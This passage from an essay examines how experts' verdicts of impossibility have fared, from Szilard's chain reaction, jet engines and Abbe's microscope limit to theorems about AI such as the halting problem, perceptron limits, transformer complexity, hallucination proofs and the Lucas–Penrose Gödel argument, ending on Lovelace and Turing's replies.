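But Szilard had no such element. Restricted Data, a blog on nuclear history, finds that the patent he filed in 1934 mostly describes a device that would not have worked. One of his reactions turned beryllium's neutrons into double neutrons, pairs stuck together that nobody had observed. Another would have used up energy instead of releasing it. The blog concludes that a physicist of 1934 could reasonably have ignored him. A reader who had studied Szilard objected in the comments that double neutrons were a respectable idea, since Rutherford had proposed them in 1920. Even so, the patent lacked the one fact it needed, that neutrons split uranium, which chemists in Berlin discovered only in December 1938.

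Physicists still had doubts after that. According to *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Enrico Fermi dismissed a chain reaction as a "remote possibility". When Isidor Rabi pressed him for a number, he said 10%, which Rabi did not consider remote. Fermi himself ran the first chain reaction on 2 December 1942. The American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* says Szilard's concept worked the first time anyone tried it. This is true of the chain reaction but overstates the success of his patent, which relied on beryllium.

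In 1933 Szilard showed that Rutherford's argument had a gap, but he did not refute its conclusion. It took physicists another five years to find a reaction that the argument had not ruled out.

### The gas turbine that was too heavy

A gas turbine compresses air and burns fuel in it, and the hot gas spins a turbine that drives the compressor. The remaining energy can turn a shaft or, in a jet engine, push the gas out of the back to produce thrust. Whittle (1945), the RAF officer who patented such a jet engine in 1930, recalled offering it to several firms that year without success, because people thought the practical difficulties of the gas turbine were too great.

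Their reason was that the leftover energy is a small difference between two large amounts, so modest losses can wipe it out. Suppose a perfect turbine would deliver 250 units of work and a perfect compressor would need 100. If both are 60% efficient, the turbine delivers 150 while the compressor needs 167, so the engine cannot keep itself running. At 70% the figures are 175 and 143, leaving 32 units. At 80% they are 200 and 125, leaving 75. Early gas turbines were near the bottom of this range and burned enormous amounts of fuel. Invention & Technology's *The Jet Plane Is Born* reports that the best design by General Electric's specialist, Sanford Moss, used four times as much fuel per horsepower as a piston engine, and that he gave up the work.

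Whittle did not accept that the losses were inevitable. In a passage that NASA's *Engines and Innovation* (2023) quotes, he also listed three advantages that a turbine has in an aircraft but not in a factory. The cold air at high altitude makes it more efficient, the aircraft's speed helps to compress the incoming air, and only part of the energy has to pass through the turbine.

On 10 June 1940 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences reported that the gas turbine was hardly feasible for aeroplanes, mainly because it would weigh too much. But Hans von Ohain in Germany and Whittle in England had both run jet engines on the ground in the spring of 1937, and a German jet had flown in August 1939. Both countries kept the work secret, so the committee could not have known that its conclusion was already wrong.

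Collections of bad predictions tend to leave out that the committee was studying gas turbines for ships. Its report, *Investigation of possibilities of gas turbine for marine propulsion* (1940), was enthusiastic about that use. Simpson and Sawyer (1950), in *The Prospects of Gas Turbines in Naval Propulsion*, credit the committee with recommending the US Navy's gas-turbine programme. They also mention that a life of 500 hours was acceptable in an aircraft engine but not in a ship's. This difference probably explains much of the committee's error about weight, because a turbine that has to run for years needs heavier parts than one that will soon be replaced.

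Whittle's W.1 jet engine, which flew in May 1941, provides a check on the weight. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Great Jet Engine Race . . . And How We Lost* (1982), it weighed 623 pounds, gave 850 pounds of thrust and drove its aircraft at 334 miles an hour. Power is thrust times speed, so the engine delivered about 757 horsepower (850 × 334 ÷ 375) and weighed about 0.8 pounds per horsepower. The best piston engines of the time weighed roughly a pound or more per horsepower, without the propeller.

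### A limit that engineers foresaw correctly

Engineers had also been right to think jets wasteful, at the speeds of the 1920s. In 1923 Edgar Buckingham of the US National Bureau of Standards calculated that at 250 miles an hour, about as fast as anyone then flew, a jet would burn at least four times as much fuel as an engine with a propeller. A jet wastes energy by leaving fast-moving gas behind it. The useful share of the energy in its exhaust is:

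> useful share = 2 / (1 + ve/v)

A jet aircraft whose exhaust leaves at 1,600 kilometres an hour relative to the aircraft puts 40% of the jet's energy into propulsion when flying at 400 kilometres an hour, and 67% at 800. Buckingham saw that jet propulsion compared better at higher speeds, but he still recommended against further research, which was sound advice only if aeroplanes stayed slow.

Propellers become less efficient at the high speeds where jets become more efficient. A propeller's tip moves forward with the aircraft as it rotates, so its speed through the air is √(v² + u²), where v is the aircraft's speed and u is the tip's rotational speed. For a propeller three metres across, turning 1,400 times a minute, u is 220 metres a second. The tip moves through the air at about 247 metres a second when the aircraft flies at 400 kilometres an hour, and at about 312 when it flies at 800.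 The speed of sound at 10,000 metres is about 300 metres a second. Near that speed, shock waves form on the blades and drag rises steeply, which wastes the engine's power.

The historian Edward Constant built a theory of invention on this case in *The Origins of the Turbojet Revolution* (1980). He uses the term "presumptive anomaly" for a situation in which existing machines still work well, but science implies that they will fail under some future condition or that a quite different machine would do much better. In 1930 no propeller aeroplane could reach 800 kilometres an hour, so nobody had seen propellers fail at that speed. Theory predicted the failure, and on Constant's account this prediction led a few people to look for another engine.

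NASA's history disputes the last part. It finds little evidence that trouble at the propeller tips influenced either Whittle or von Ohain, and argues that the jet's simplicity attracted them at a time when piston engines were being given extra cylinders, superchargers and coolers. Engine makers mostly ignored what they could have learned from aerodynamics. A 1935 conference in Rome treated supersonic flight seriously, and von Ohain later said the conference should have terrified engine makers. But Invention & Technology notes that Whittle, as a cadet, wrote about aircraft flying at 500 miles an hour in the stratosphere, where propellers perform badly, so he fits Constant's theory at least partly. The objection is about the inventors' motives and doesn't affect the prediction about propellers.

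The speed limit on propeller aircraft applies to a particular design, and it is not sharp. Time reported during the Second World War that the B-29 bomber's 16-foot propellers turned at only a third of the engine's speed, to keep their tips from nearing the speed of sound. The Soviet Tu-95 bomber later passed 800 kilometres an hour on slow-turning propellers, though they were very noisy.

### Limits that hold while engineers go round them

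In his 1901 article Newcomb mentioned in passing that light itself limits how much a microscope can reveal. He was referring to a result that the German physicist Ernst Abbe had published in 1873. Light spreads out as it passes through a lens, so a single point becomes a small blur, and two points too close together merge into one. The smallest separation that a microscope can show is about:

> d = λ / (2 · NA)

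Here λ is the wavelength of the light and NA is the numerical aperture, which measures how wide a cone of light the lens gathers. Green light has a wavelength of about 500 nanometres and an excellent lens has a numerical aperture of 1.4, which gives a limit of about 180 nanometres. A typical protein is a few nanometres across, so for more than a century biologists assumed that an ordinary light microscope could never show how proteins are arranged in a cell.

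Abbe's formula is still correct, but today's super-resolution microscopes routinely show details of 20 nanometres. One kind uses dye molecules that can be switched on and off. The microscope lights up a random few at a time so that their blurs do not overlap, and a computer finds the centre of each blur. The uncertainty in the centre's position is roughly s/√N, where s is the spread of the blur and N is the number of particles of light collected from it. With a spread of 100 nanometres and 400 particles, the uncertainty is 5 nanometres. The microscope then switches those molecules off and lights up others, repeating this thousands of times to build a map of the molecules. Another kind, developed by Stefan Hell, uses a second, ring-shaped beam to switch off all the dye except in the middle of the spot. Hell, Eric Betzig and William Moerner shared the 2014 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this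 work.

Each molecule's image is still a blur as wide as Abbe predicted. His formula describes when a lens can separate two points that shine at the same time, but biologists wanted to know where the molecules were. The two problems seemed to be the same until somebody found a way to make the molecules shine at different times, so that each could be located separately.

Chipmakers print circuits with light, so the same formula applies to them. Igor Markov's 2014 review in Nature, *Limits on fundamental limits to computation*, treats this as one of several limits that the industry ran into and avoided. Light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, shone through water at an aperture of 1.35, can print lines no closer together than about 72 nanometres. Manufacturers print one set of lines and then a second set in the gaps, which halves the spacing but adds steps. Another supposed barrier was the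 insulating layer inside each transistor, which had become only a few atoms thick, so current leaked through it. Around 2007 manufacturers switched to a hafnium-based material, which has the same electrical effect in a thicker layer.

Markov also distinguishes loose limits from tight ones. Even when a limit is proven to exist, engineers may hit a different one first. Physics sets a minimum of about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules for erasing one bit of information at room temperature, but the chips of 2014 used thousands of times as much energy for each operation, so this limit was almost no help in predicting what their successors could do. Carnot's limit is much tighter, since a good power station gets more than halfway to it.

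### Clarke's two causes of error

In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), Clarke sorted the experts' mistakes into two kinds. In a failure of nerve, the expert has all the relevant facts but cannot accept what they imply. In a failure of imagination, the expert reasons correctly from the known facts but doesn't allow for the decisive one, which is still undiscovered. Newcomb was Clarke's example of the first, and Rutherford of the second.

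Clarke's first law, from the same book, is that a distinguished but elderly scientist is almost certainly right when calling something possible and very probably wrong when calling it impossible. Clarke counted physicists over 30 as elderly. His second law is that the only way to find the limits of the possible is to go a little way past them. His third, that any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic, doesn't help in finding those limits.

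Abbe fits neither kind of failure, because he made no error. People who trusted the formula applied it to a task it did not cover. Buckingham's fuel figures were sound for the speeds he considered. The academy committee is harder to classify. It lacked decisive facts, but these were military secrets, not undiscovered laws. Its doubts about weight seem to have come from looking at turbines built for other jobs, and I doubt nerve or imagination had much to do with it.

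Forecasters will find the scheme hard to use because they have to know the outcome to apply it. A critic could fairly have told Rutherford that he had not allowed for a fact nobody had discovered yet, but any inventor of a perpetual motion machine can tell skeptics the same thing.

### The verdicts that nobody collects

Few people write down correct verdicts of impossibility, because they make dull reading. Suppose experts declare 1,050 things impossible and are right about 1,000 of them. If collectors of quotations pick up 40 of the 50 mistakes and only 10 of the correct verdicts, 80% of their list will be mistakes, even though experts were wrong less than 5% of the time. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. But a list compiled this way would look much the same whether experts were usually right or usually wrong, and Clarke's first law rests on that sort of list.

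Newcomb's article is a small, unfiltered sample of one expert's judgments about what can be done. He rightly ridiculed a party that Congress had paid to make rain in Texas with explosives. He was also right that nobody can square the circle with ruler and compass, which mathematicians had already proved. He calculated that an airship would need a thousand times the bulk of a railway train carrying the same load, and concluded that airships would never be ordinary transport for passengers and freight, which they have not become. He was wrong about the aeroplane, and people quote that prediction. He also saw a weakness in the optimists' favourite argument, "We have seen many wonders, therefore nothing is impossible", which he thought a poor guide to wonders that people had long sought and never found.

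Correct and mistaken judgments that a machine is impossible can look alike when they are made. In December 1848 Scientific American, in a passage that the bookseller Ptak reprints, called flying machines and perpetual motion "very old and unfortunate acquaintances". The impossibility of perpetual motion is now textbook physics, but dismissing flying machines has become a famous kind of blunder.

Counting every verdict would not settle the matter either. We know a verdict was mistaken once somebody builds the machine, but someone like Szilard may still overturn a verdict that has held so far. In 1775 the Paris Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine perpetual motion machines or solutions to three ancient geometry problems, including squaring the circle. It was right about all four, decades before anyone had the proofs, though it had little evidence beyond a long history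 of failures. Human flight had just as long a history of failure, yet eight years later a balloon built by the Montgolfier brothers carried two men over Paris.

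## What do theorems prove about AI that has not been built?

In 1837 Pierre Wantzel settled two of the Paris Academy's three geometry problems by proving that nobody can double a cube or trisect every angle with ruler and compass. Ferdinand von Lindemann proved the same about squaring the circle in 1882. Starting from a given length, a ruler and compass can produce only the lengths you can get by adding, subtracting, multiplying, dividing and taking square roots. Trisecting a 60-degree angle requires a length that no sequence of those steps produces, so any ruler-and-compass construction will fail, including those nobody has tried yet. Wantzel's theorem doesn't cover marked rulers, and Archimedes knew how to trisect any angle with a compass and a ruler that has two marks on it.

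A proof about AI that starts with "take any program" covers even programs that nobody will write for another century, and no amount of money or talent will get around it. How much we can learn from it about those programs depends on its assumptions about the machine and its definition of failure. People who cite these theorems in arguments about AI often leave out both.

### No program can check every program

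In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape, following a fixed table of rules. Given enough tape and time, such a machine can compute anything that a digital computer can, so no AI running on a digital computer can solve a problem that the machine can't. Turing proved that such problems exist. The best known is the halting problem, which is to determine, for any program and input, whether the program will ever stop. Later writers recast Turing's argument in this form.

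Suppose someone writes a program H that always answers this question correctly. A programmer could then use H to build another program, D, which takes the text of a program as its input:

1. D uses H to find out whether the input program would stop when working on its own text.
2. If H's answer is yes, D goes into an endless loop.
3. If H's answer is no, D stops.

When D receives its own text as input, it stops if H answers no and runs forever if H answers yes. H is wrong either way, so H cannot exist. Building a case that contradicts whatever answer the machine gives is called a diagonal argument, and several theorems about AI reuse it.

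In 1953 the American logician Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to nearly every question about what programs do. Suppose a checker could tell whether any given program will ever print the word "attack". We could then find out whether a program P stops by applying the checker to a new program that runs P with its output hidden and then prints "attack". The new program prints the word exactly when P stops, so the checker would solve the halting problem. The same reasoning works for any property of what a program computes, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it.

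*Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (Alfonseca et al., 2021) uses this kind of argument to show that no program can decide for every possible AI whether it will harm people. This leaves open whether anyone can show that one particular AI is safe. The theorem rules out a checker that takes any program as input, always finishes and is never wrong, but it allows one that sometimes answers "don't know".

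Engineers already use such checkers. In 2003 a French program called Astrée proved that the main flight-control software of the Airbus A340 could never divide by zero or make certain other errors. Astrée sometimes raises false alarms. Engineers also keep flight software simple, which makes it easier to check. Mathematicians have also settled the halting problem for whole families of small programs. There are about 17 trillion Turing machines with five internal states and two symbols, and in 2024 an online group, the Busy Beaver Challenge, finished working out which of them stop when started on a blank tape. Of those that stop, the longest-running takes 47,176,870 steps.

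A single pass through a neural network always takes a fixed number of steps, so the halting problem does not apply to it. Nobody knows how to prove that a large language model is harmless, but that is because of its size and the difficulty of defining harm. Rice's theorem would not prevent an engineer from choosing a design because it came with such a proof.

### What one layer of a neural network cannot do

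In the late 1950s the American psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built the perceptron, an early neural network that learned to sort simple pictures. Its output unit multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds up the results and switches on if the total exceeds a threshold. In their book *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT proved that a perceptron cannot do some simple tasks.

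The standard example is the exclusive-or function, which should give 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. With weights a and b and a threshold t, the unit has to meet four conditions:

| First input | Second input | Correct output | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 ≤ t |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | a > t |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | b > t |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | a + b ≤ t |

Adding the two middle conditions gives a + b > 2t. Since t is at least 0, 2t is at least t, so a + b > t. This contradicts the condition in the last row. More training can't help, because no weights satisfy all the conditions.

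One extra layer, with two units between the inputs and the output, solves the problem. The first unit switches on if at least one input is 1, and the second switches on only if both are. The output unit subtracts the second result from the first and switches on if the difference is more than a half. The difference is 1 − 0 = 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 1 − 1 = 0 when both are.

Minsky and Papert knew this, and their main theorems were more general than the exclusive-or example. They gave the perceptron a layer of fixed detectors, each taking input from part of a picture, and proved that it could not compute whether the number of black dots was odd or even unless at least one detector took input from the entire picture. Exclusive-or is the same problem for a picture of two dots, each black or white.

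Minsky and Papert also suspected that extending the work to networks with more layers would be "sterile", though they called for research to find out. At the time nobody had a good way to train such networks. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, which works out how much each weight contributed to an error and adjusts it accordingly. Networks with several layers then learned exclusive-or and much harder things, and nearly all of today's AI systems learn this way. The suspicion was badly wrong, but the theorem still holds because it covered only networks with one layer.

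### What a transformer cannot do in one pass

Most language models are transformers, networks that process text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words). To choose the next token, a transformer passes the whole text through a fixed number of layers, each of which works on all the tokens at once. This suits modern chips, which do many calculations at the same time, but it limits how many steps the model can take one after another.

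William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal worked out how this limits the model in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023). They assumed that the number of digits in each number inside the model grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. They then proved that one pass can do no more than a circuit with a fixed number of layers of threshold units, where the number of units may grow as a power of the text's length. The class of problems that such circuits solve is called TC⁰. The units are much like Rosenblatt's, so the theorem concerns a fixed number of layers in almost the same sense as Minsky and Papert's did.

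A player watches someone rearrange five cups many times, in varying ways, and must work out their final order. The player could follow the moves one by one. A shortcut is to merge the moves in pairs, because any two rearrangements in a row are equivalent to a single one. A thousand moves become 500, then 250, and so on down to one, in 10 rounds. But the number of rounds grows with the number of moves, and a million moves need 20. Complexity theorists believe that no circuit with a fixed number of layers can solve this problem at every length, though nobody had proved it when Merrill and Sabharwal wrote. If the theorists are right, any given transformer will fail to solve it in one pass once the sequence is long enough.

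The theorem does not indicate how long that is, and the limit may be very loose. If each round of merging took five layers, a model with 100 layers could in principle handle a million moves. Merrill and Sabharwal later proved in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) that, for this kind of task, it is enough for the number of layers to grow with the logarithm of the length.

A model can avoid the limit more easily by writing down its intermediate steps, which researchers call a chain of thought. After each move, the model writes out the new order of the cups. The next step is then simple, because it needs only that line and the next move. The model reads what it has already written before producing each new token, so the number of steps it can take in sequence grows with the amount it writes.

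Merrill and Sabharwal's *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024) shows how much it helps a transformer to write out intermediate steps. For an input of n tokens, a number of steps proportional to log n adds little. A number proportional to n is enough to follow the cups, under a mild assumption about how the layers process their numbers. If the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of n, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that also grows as some fixed power of n.

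These results concern whether suitable weights exist, and they do not guarantee that training will find them. Researchers had also already found by experiment in 2022 that models do better on arithmetic when they write out their working, so in this case the theory mostly explained a technique that people were already using.

### Must language models make things up?

A language model hallucinates when it presents something false as fact. Several researchers have published theorems about hallucination. The popular argument that small errors must pile up over a long answer is not one of them, and it depends on an assumption about how errors behave.

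Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) used a diagonal argument in *Hallucination is Inevitable*. They define a hallucination as any difference between a model's answer and the correct answer, which is given by some computable function. Given a list of models and a list of questions, they choose the function so that the correct answer to the first question differs from the first model's answer, the correct answer to the second question differs from the second model's, and so on. Every model on the list then gets at least one answer wrong. Banerjee and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion using the halting problem.

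*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes from this that developers should aim to reduce hallucinations, since they can never eliminate them, and that models need outside help such as document searches and human checks. I think this reads too much into the proof. The correct answers in the proof come from a computable function, so some program gets every one of them right. The theorem shows that no single program is right in every possible world, but it leaves open whether some program is always right in ours. The proof also doesn't depend on neural networks, so it applies equally to a pocket calculator. A document search is a program too, so the theorem still covers a model that uses one.

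The theorem also doesn't show how often errors happen. Suzuki, He, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the theorem but prove that enough good training data can make errors as rare as one likes. This is possible because an infinite set of questions can still come up very rarely. Suppose that half of all questions are one line long, a quarter are two lines, an eighth are three, and so on. Questions longer than 20 lines then make up about one in a million. A model that got all of those wrong would fail on infinitely many questions, but few users would notice. The proof assumes, however, that future questions will resemble the training data.

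*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai and colleagues, 2025) examines why ordinary training produces false statements. In the first stage of training, a model learns to imitate a large collection of text. Some facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, follow no pattern, so the model can't work them out from other facts. Kalai and colleagues proved that if a model imitates its text well, its error rate on such facts is at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of the birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

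This bound applies to a model that always gives an answer and has had only the first stage of training. Later training could teach it to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. If a correct answer scores one point and anything else scores zero, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. They propose telling the model in advance to answer only if it is more than, for example, 90% sure, and deducting nine points for each mistake. Guessing then raises the expected score only when the model's chance of being right is above 90%. They also note that anyone can build a system that never hallucinates by combining a list of known answers with a calculator and having it reply "I don't know" to everything else, which shows that the problem is in how people train and test models.

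Varin Sikka and Vishal Sikka (2025) argue in *Hallucination Stations* that a language model cannot reliably solve a problem that needs more computation than the model does in one pass, and cannot check another system's solution to it either. Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, performs about 109 billion arithmetic operations in one pass on any 17-token prompt. The number of operations grows roughly with the square of the prompt's length. A theorem from 1965, which also uses a diagonal argument, shows that some problems need more than that.

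This is right for a single pass, although one of the examples is weak. The example is multiplying matrices (grids of numbers), which takes about n³ steps by the textbook method for n-by-n grids. But two such grids contain 2n² numbers, so a prompt that lists them has at least 2n² tokens. The square of that is 4n⁴, which is more than n³, so counting operations doesn't show that the model must fail.

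Sikka and Sikka doubt that models that write out their reasoning escape the limit, because they can write only a limited amount. That may be true of some tasks, but the limit is then on how much the model can write. A model with access to a computer can also write a ten-line program and run it. Some of the hardest cases, such as checking that a route through a very large number of cities is the shortest possible, may be too hard for any computer, and so would not show a limit specific to language models.

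The results differ a great deal in what they allow the system to do:

| Result | Answering "I don't know" | Using tools | Taking more steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Counts as an error unless it is the correct answer | Still covered, because model and tool together are a program | Still covered |
| Kalai and colleagues | Avoids the error | Can avoid the error by looking up the fact | Does not supply a fact the model never learned |
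| Sikka and Sikka | Not part of the argument | Avoids the limit if the tool does the computation | Avoids the limit if the budget is large enough |

No theorem in the table shows that a system must often mislead its users if it is allowed to look things up, run programs and admit ignorance.

### Does Gödel's theorem separate minds from machines?

The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose tried to prove something stronger, that human mathematicians can do what no computer ever will. They relied on a theorem that the Austrian logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. It covers any set of rules for proving statements about whole numbers that a computer could apply and that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. If the rules are consistent, meaning that they never lead to a contradiction, there is a true statement G that they cannot prove. G is a statement about numbers that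 amounts to "these rules do not prove G".

A computer that produces theorems follows such rules. In *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961), Lucas argued that a human mathematician can always see that the computer's G is true, so no computer can match the human mind. Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), and concluded that the brain must depend on undiscovered physics that no computer can simulate.

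But Gödel's theorem shows only that G is true if the rules are consistent, and the computer can usually prove that too. To do better than the computer, the mathematician has to know that the rules are consistent. Hilary Putnam made this objection in 1960, before Lucas's paper appeared. Rules that capture everything a human mathematician can prove might be far too complicated for anyone to check. People misjudge the consistency of even short sets of rules. The German logician Gottlob Frege spent years building arithmetic on a few logical laws that he thought were sound, until Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902 with a contradiction.

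Penrose replied that mathematicians can correct their mistakes, and that some mathematical truths are beyond serious doubt. That may be so, but besides confidence in individual truths, the argument requires that a mathematician can look at a program and know that everything it will ever prove is true. A program might produce exactly the truths that people can establish without anyone being able to recognise that it does.

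People also seem to have similar blind spots. In a reply to Lucas, the philosopher C. H. Whiteley suggested a sentence along the lines of "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone else can see that it is true, but Lucas could not assert it without contradicting himself. This does not mean that Lucas was a worse thinker than his readers.

Even if the argument worked, it would not show that computers will fail at any useful task. The G of a large AI system would be an enormous statement about numbers that nobody would otherwise care about. Meanwhile, in October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a single internal model, three of which it later withdrew. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* reports one count in which the manuscripts settled 90 of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics. Turing answered the objection in a 1947 lecture. He observed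 that Gödel's theorem concerns machines that never make mistakes, and that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent".

### Limits that experts believed without a proof

The schoolbook method for multiplying two numbers of n digits takes about n² steps. Around 1960 the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov conjectured that no method could do much better. Within a week, Anatoly Karatsuba, a student in his seminar, found a method that takes about n^1.58 steps. In 1971 Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen got close to n log n and conjectured that n log n was the best possible. *Integer multiplication in time O(n log n)*, by Harvey and van der Hoeven, achieved n log n. Ignoring constant factors, multiplying two numbers of a million binary digits takes a trillion steps at n², about three billion at n^1.58 and about 20 million at n log n.

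The conjecture held that a certain speed was achievable and that no method could be faster. UNSW's *David Harvey* (2019) credits the new algorithm with settling only the first half. No one had proved that a faster method was impossible. According to Communications of the ACM, no one thought that the number of steps could come down to roughly n, which would make multiplying as easy as adding, but this was also unproven.

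On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published AI-generated algorithms that multiply integers in very slightly fewer than n log n steps, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse*. David Harvey, one of the two people who had found an n log n algorithm, noted that month that n log n had been widely believed to be the best possible. The saving is far too small to be useful in practice. But an expert who had called n log n a law of mathematics would have been wrong, even though nobody had beaten it for half a century.

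The claim had always depended on the type of machine as well. Harvey and van der Hoeven counted steps on a Turing machine with several tapes, which has to wind through a tape to reach a distant digit. In 1980 Schönhage showed that a machine able to jump directly between stored items can multiply in a number of steps proportional to n.

Later in October, an OpenAI model refuted another widely used assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, according to Aaronson (2026) in *More podcasts, conversations, talks*. The hypothesis concerns the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for n variables satisfies every condition in a long list, where a typical condition is "A or B or not C". There are 2ⁿ choices to try. The hypothesis held that every method for this problem takes exponential time, so that each extra variable multiplies the work by at least some fixed factor greater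 than one. The running time of the model's algorithm grows roughly like exp(n/√log n), which is still enormous but, for large n, smaller than any true exponential.

Researchers had derived many other limits from that hypothesis and its stronger versions, including some about AI. A transformer compares every token with every other token, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of comparisons. *On the Computational Complexity of Self-Attention* (Keles et al., 2022) proved that no method can do substantially better unless a stronger version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. If the original hypothesis is false, so is the stronger version. The conclusion about transformers may still be true, but this proof no longer supports it.

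Experts have also erred in the other direction. Multiplying two grids of n rows and n columns produces n² numbers, so it takes at least about n² steps, and many researchers expected someone to eventually get close to that minimum. In November 2026 OpenAI proved that this is impossible. Any circuit that works for all possible entries and uses only the four arithmetic operations needs at least half of n^2.25 multiplications and divisions, even without counting additions. For grids with 10,000 rows, that means at least 500 million, compared with 100 million numbers in the answer. According to the Russian news report *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026), the computer-checked version of the proof covers circuits that never divide. An algorithm from October gets arbitrarily close to the same exponent, so the lowest possible exponent is now known to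 be 2.25.

The proof works by contradiction, starting from networks that check whether a list contains repeated items. If anyone could multiply matrices with an exponent below 2.25, they could compress many of these networks into one smaller than a proven minimum. Kasanmascheff, in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*, reports that Aaronson was most surprised that anyone could prove an exponent above 2 at all.

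The surprise is understandable because such proofs are so rare. The minimum for checking lists was itself new, and readers outside OpenAI noticed it only after the paper came out. Every earlier bound for a similar problem on circuits of ordinary logic gates grew only in proportion to the length of the input. In Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026), Ryan Williams of MIT describes the area as essentially a black hole for research since the early 1970s. So for decades most of the limits that computer scientists relied on were conjectures, and it was easy to forget which ones had been proved.

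### Requirements drawn from a single example

A theorem about a machine starts from a definition of it. There is no agreed definition of general intelligence, so some people start from the one example they have, the human mind. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, July 2026) uses this approach to derive constraints on any general intelligence. Bakshi, a lawyer in New Delhi, drew on AI research, anthropology, law and economics. Each constraint had to be necessary for any general intelligence, distinct from the others and supported by at least two independent research traditions. Bakshi started with 30 candidates and, after merging some, kept 23, including symbol grounding (words have to connect to things in the world), causal reasoning, a body and the ability to pass on culture.

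Bakshi concludes that no single advance in design can give machines general intelligence, because progress on one constraint does not carry over to the others, but does not claim that it is impossible. Bakshi also makes five testable predictions, which are much better than the usual list of things that AI supposedly lacks. One is that progress in symbol grounding will not bring progress in causal reasoning. This prediction fails if scores for the two correlate above 0.7 across at least ten families of leading models within a year.

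The argument is weakest in claiming that its constraints are necessary for general intelligence. Bakshi admits that human intelligence is a sample of one, and that a constraint might apply to people but not to every general intelligence. Bakshi argues more firmly that symbol grounding and causal reasoning are necessary, but concedes that the evidence does not settle whether every general intelligence needs a body or social intelligence.

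I don't see how the method could settle whether a general intelligence needs all 23 abilities. Every human being has a body and grew up in a culture, so comparing people can't show what a mind without either would be unable to do. Someone who studied only birds could have listed feathers, hollow bones and flapping among the requirements of flight. If all five of Bakshi's predictions came true, that would show that different abilities tend to improve separately in the AI systems people have built, but not that a general intelligence needs all of them.

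## What became of the things AI was said to be unable to do?

Unlike Bakshi, who could study working AI systems, Ada Lovelace had to judge a machine that nobody ever built. The Analytical Engine, which Charles Babbage designed in the 1830s, would have been a general-purpose computer made of gears and controlled by punched cards. In 1843 Lovelace published a translation of an article about it, with long notes of her own. In one of them she worked out, step by step, how the engine could calculate the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence that appears in many mathematical formulas.

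### Lovelace, Turing and originality

In the same note, Lovelace warned that the Analytical Engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything". It could do whatever people knew how to order it to do, but it had "no power of anticipating any analytical relations or truths". She did suggest that it might compose elaborate music if someone could put the rules of harmony into a form it could handle. But she doubted that it could originate anything because somebody had to plan every operation in advance, so it seemed that the engine could produce only what the planner had put in.

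Alan Turing replied in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) that the Analytical Engine was a universal machine, so with enough storage and speed it could imitate any digital computer. Lovelace's claim therefore applies to digital computers in general. If any of them can originate something, a large enough Analytical Engine could have done so too, though very slowly.

Turing said that machines often surprised him, usually because he had not carefully worked out what they would do. He thought people denied that machines could surprise us because they assumed that a mind sees all the consequences of a fact as soon as it learns it. But someone can learn the rules of chess in an afternoon and still not know the best opening move. Turing also proposed building a machine that learns, and predicted that its teacher would often have little idea of what was going on inside it.

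An OpenAI model's result from May 2026 is a good test of Lovelace's claim. The problem is to place a given number of points on a sheet of paper so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. In 1946 Paul Erdős conjectured that a square grid, suitably scaled, gives close to the largest possible number of pairs. The model found a better arrangement, which gains roughly 1% more pairs each time the number of points doubles. It used algebraic number theory, which specialists had known for decades but had thought far-fetched for a problem about points on a page. According to The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed*, the mathematician Thomas Bloom said a person would have had to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove the conjecture, think of moving the construction into other number systems and know a specialised theory well enough to do it.

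Nobody knew how to order a machine to find that arrangement, because nobody knew it existed. A defender of Lovelace can still correctly say that the computer only carried out its program, but this is true of every computer whatever it produces, so it no longer rules out any particular result.

Turing also discussed "arguments from various disabilities", in which people accept that machines can do many things but insist that none will ever do X. His examples of X included learning from experience, using words properly, telling right from wrong, enjoying strawberries and cream, and doing something really new. People seldom gave reasons for these claims, and Turing suspected that they were generalising from the machines they had seen, most of which were ugly, had one narrow purpose and could store very little. He expected that explaining how a machine might do X would not impress them, because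 they would think the method "really rather base". Computers have since learned from experience and used words well, but no test of a machine's output could show whether it enjoys strawberries.

### Dreyfus and the rules nobody could finish writing

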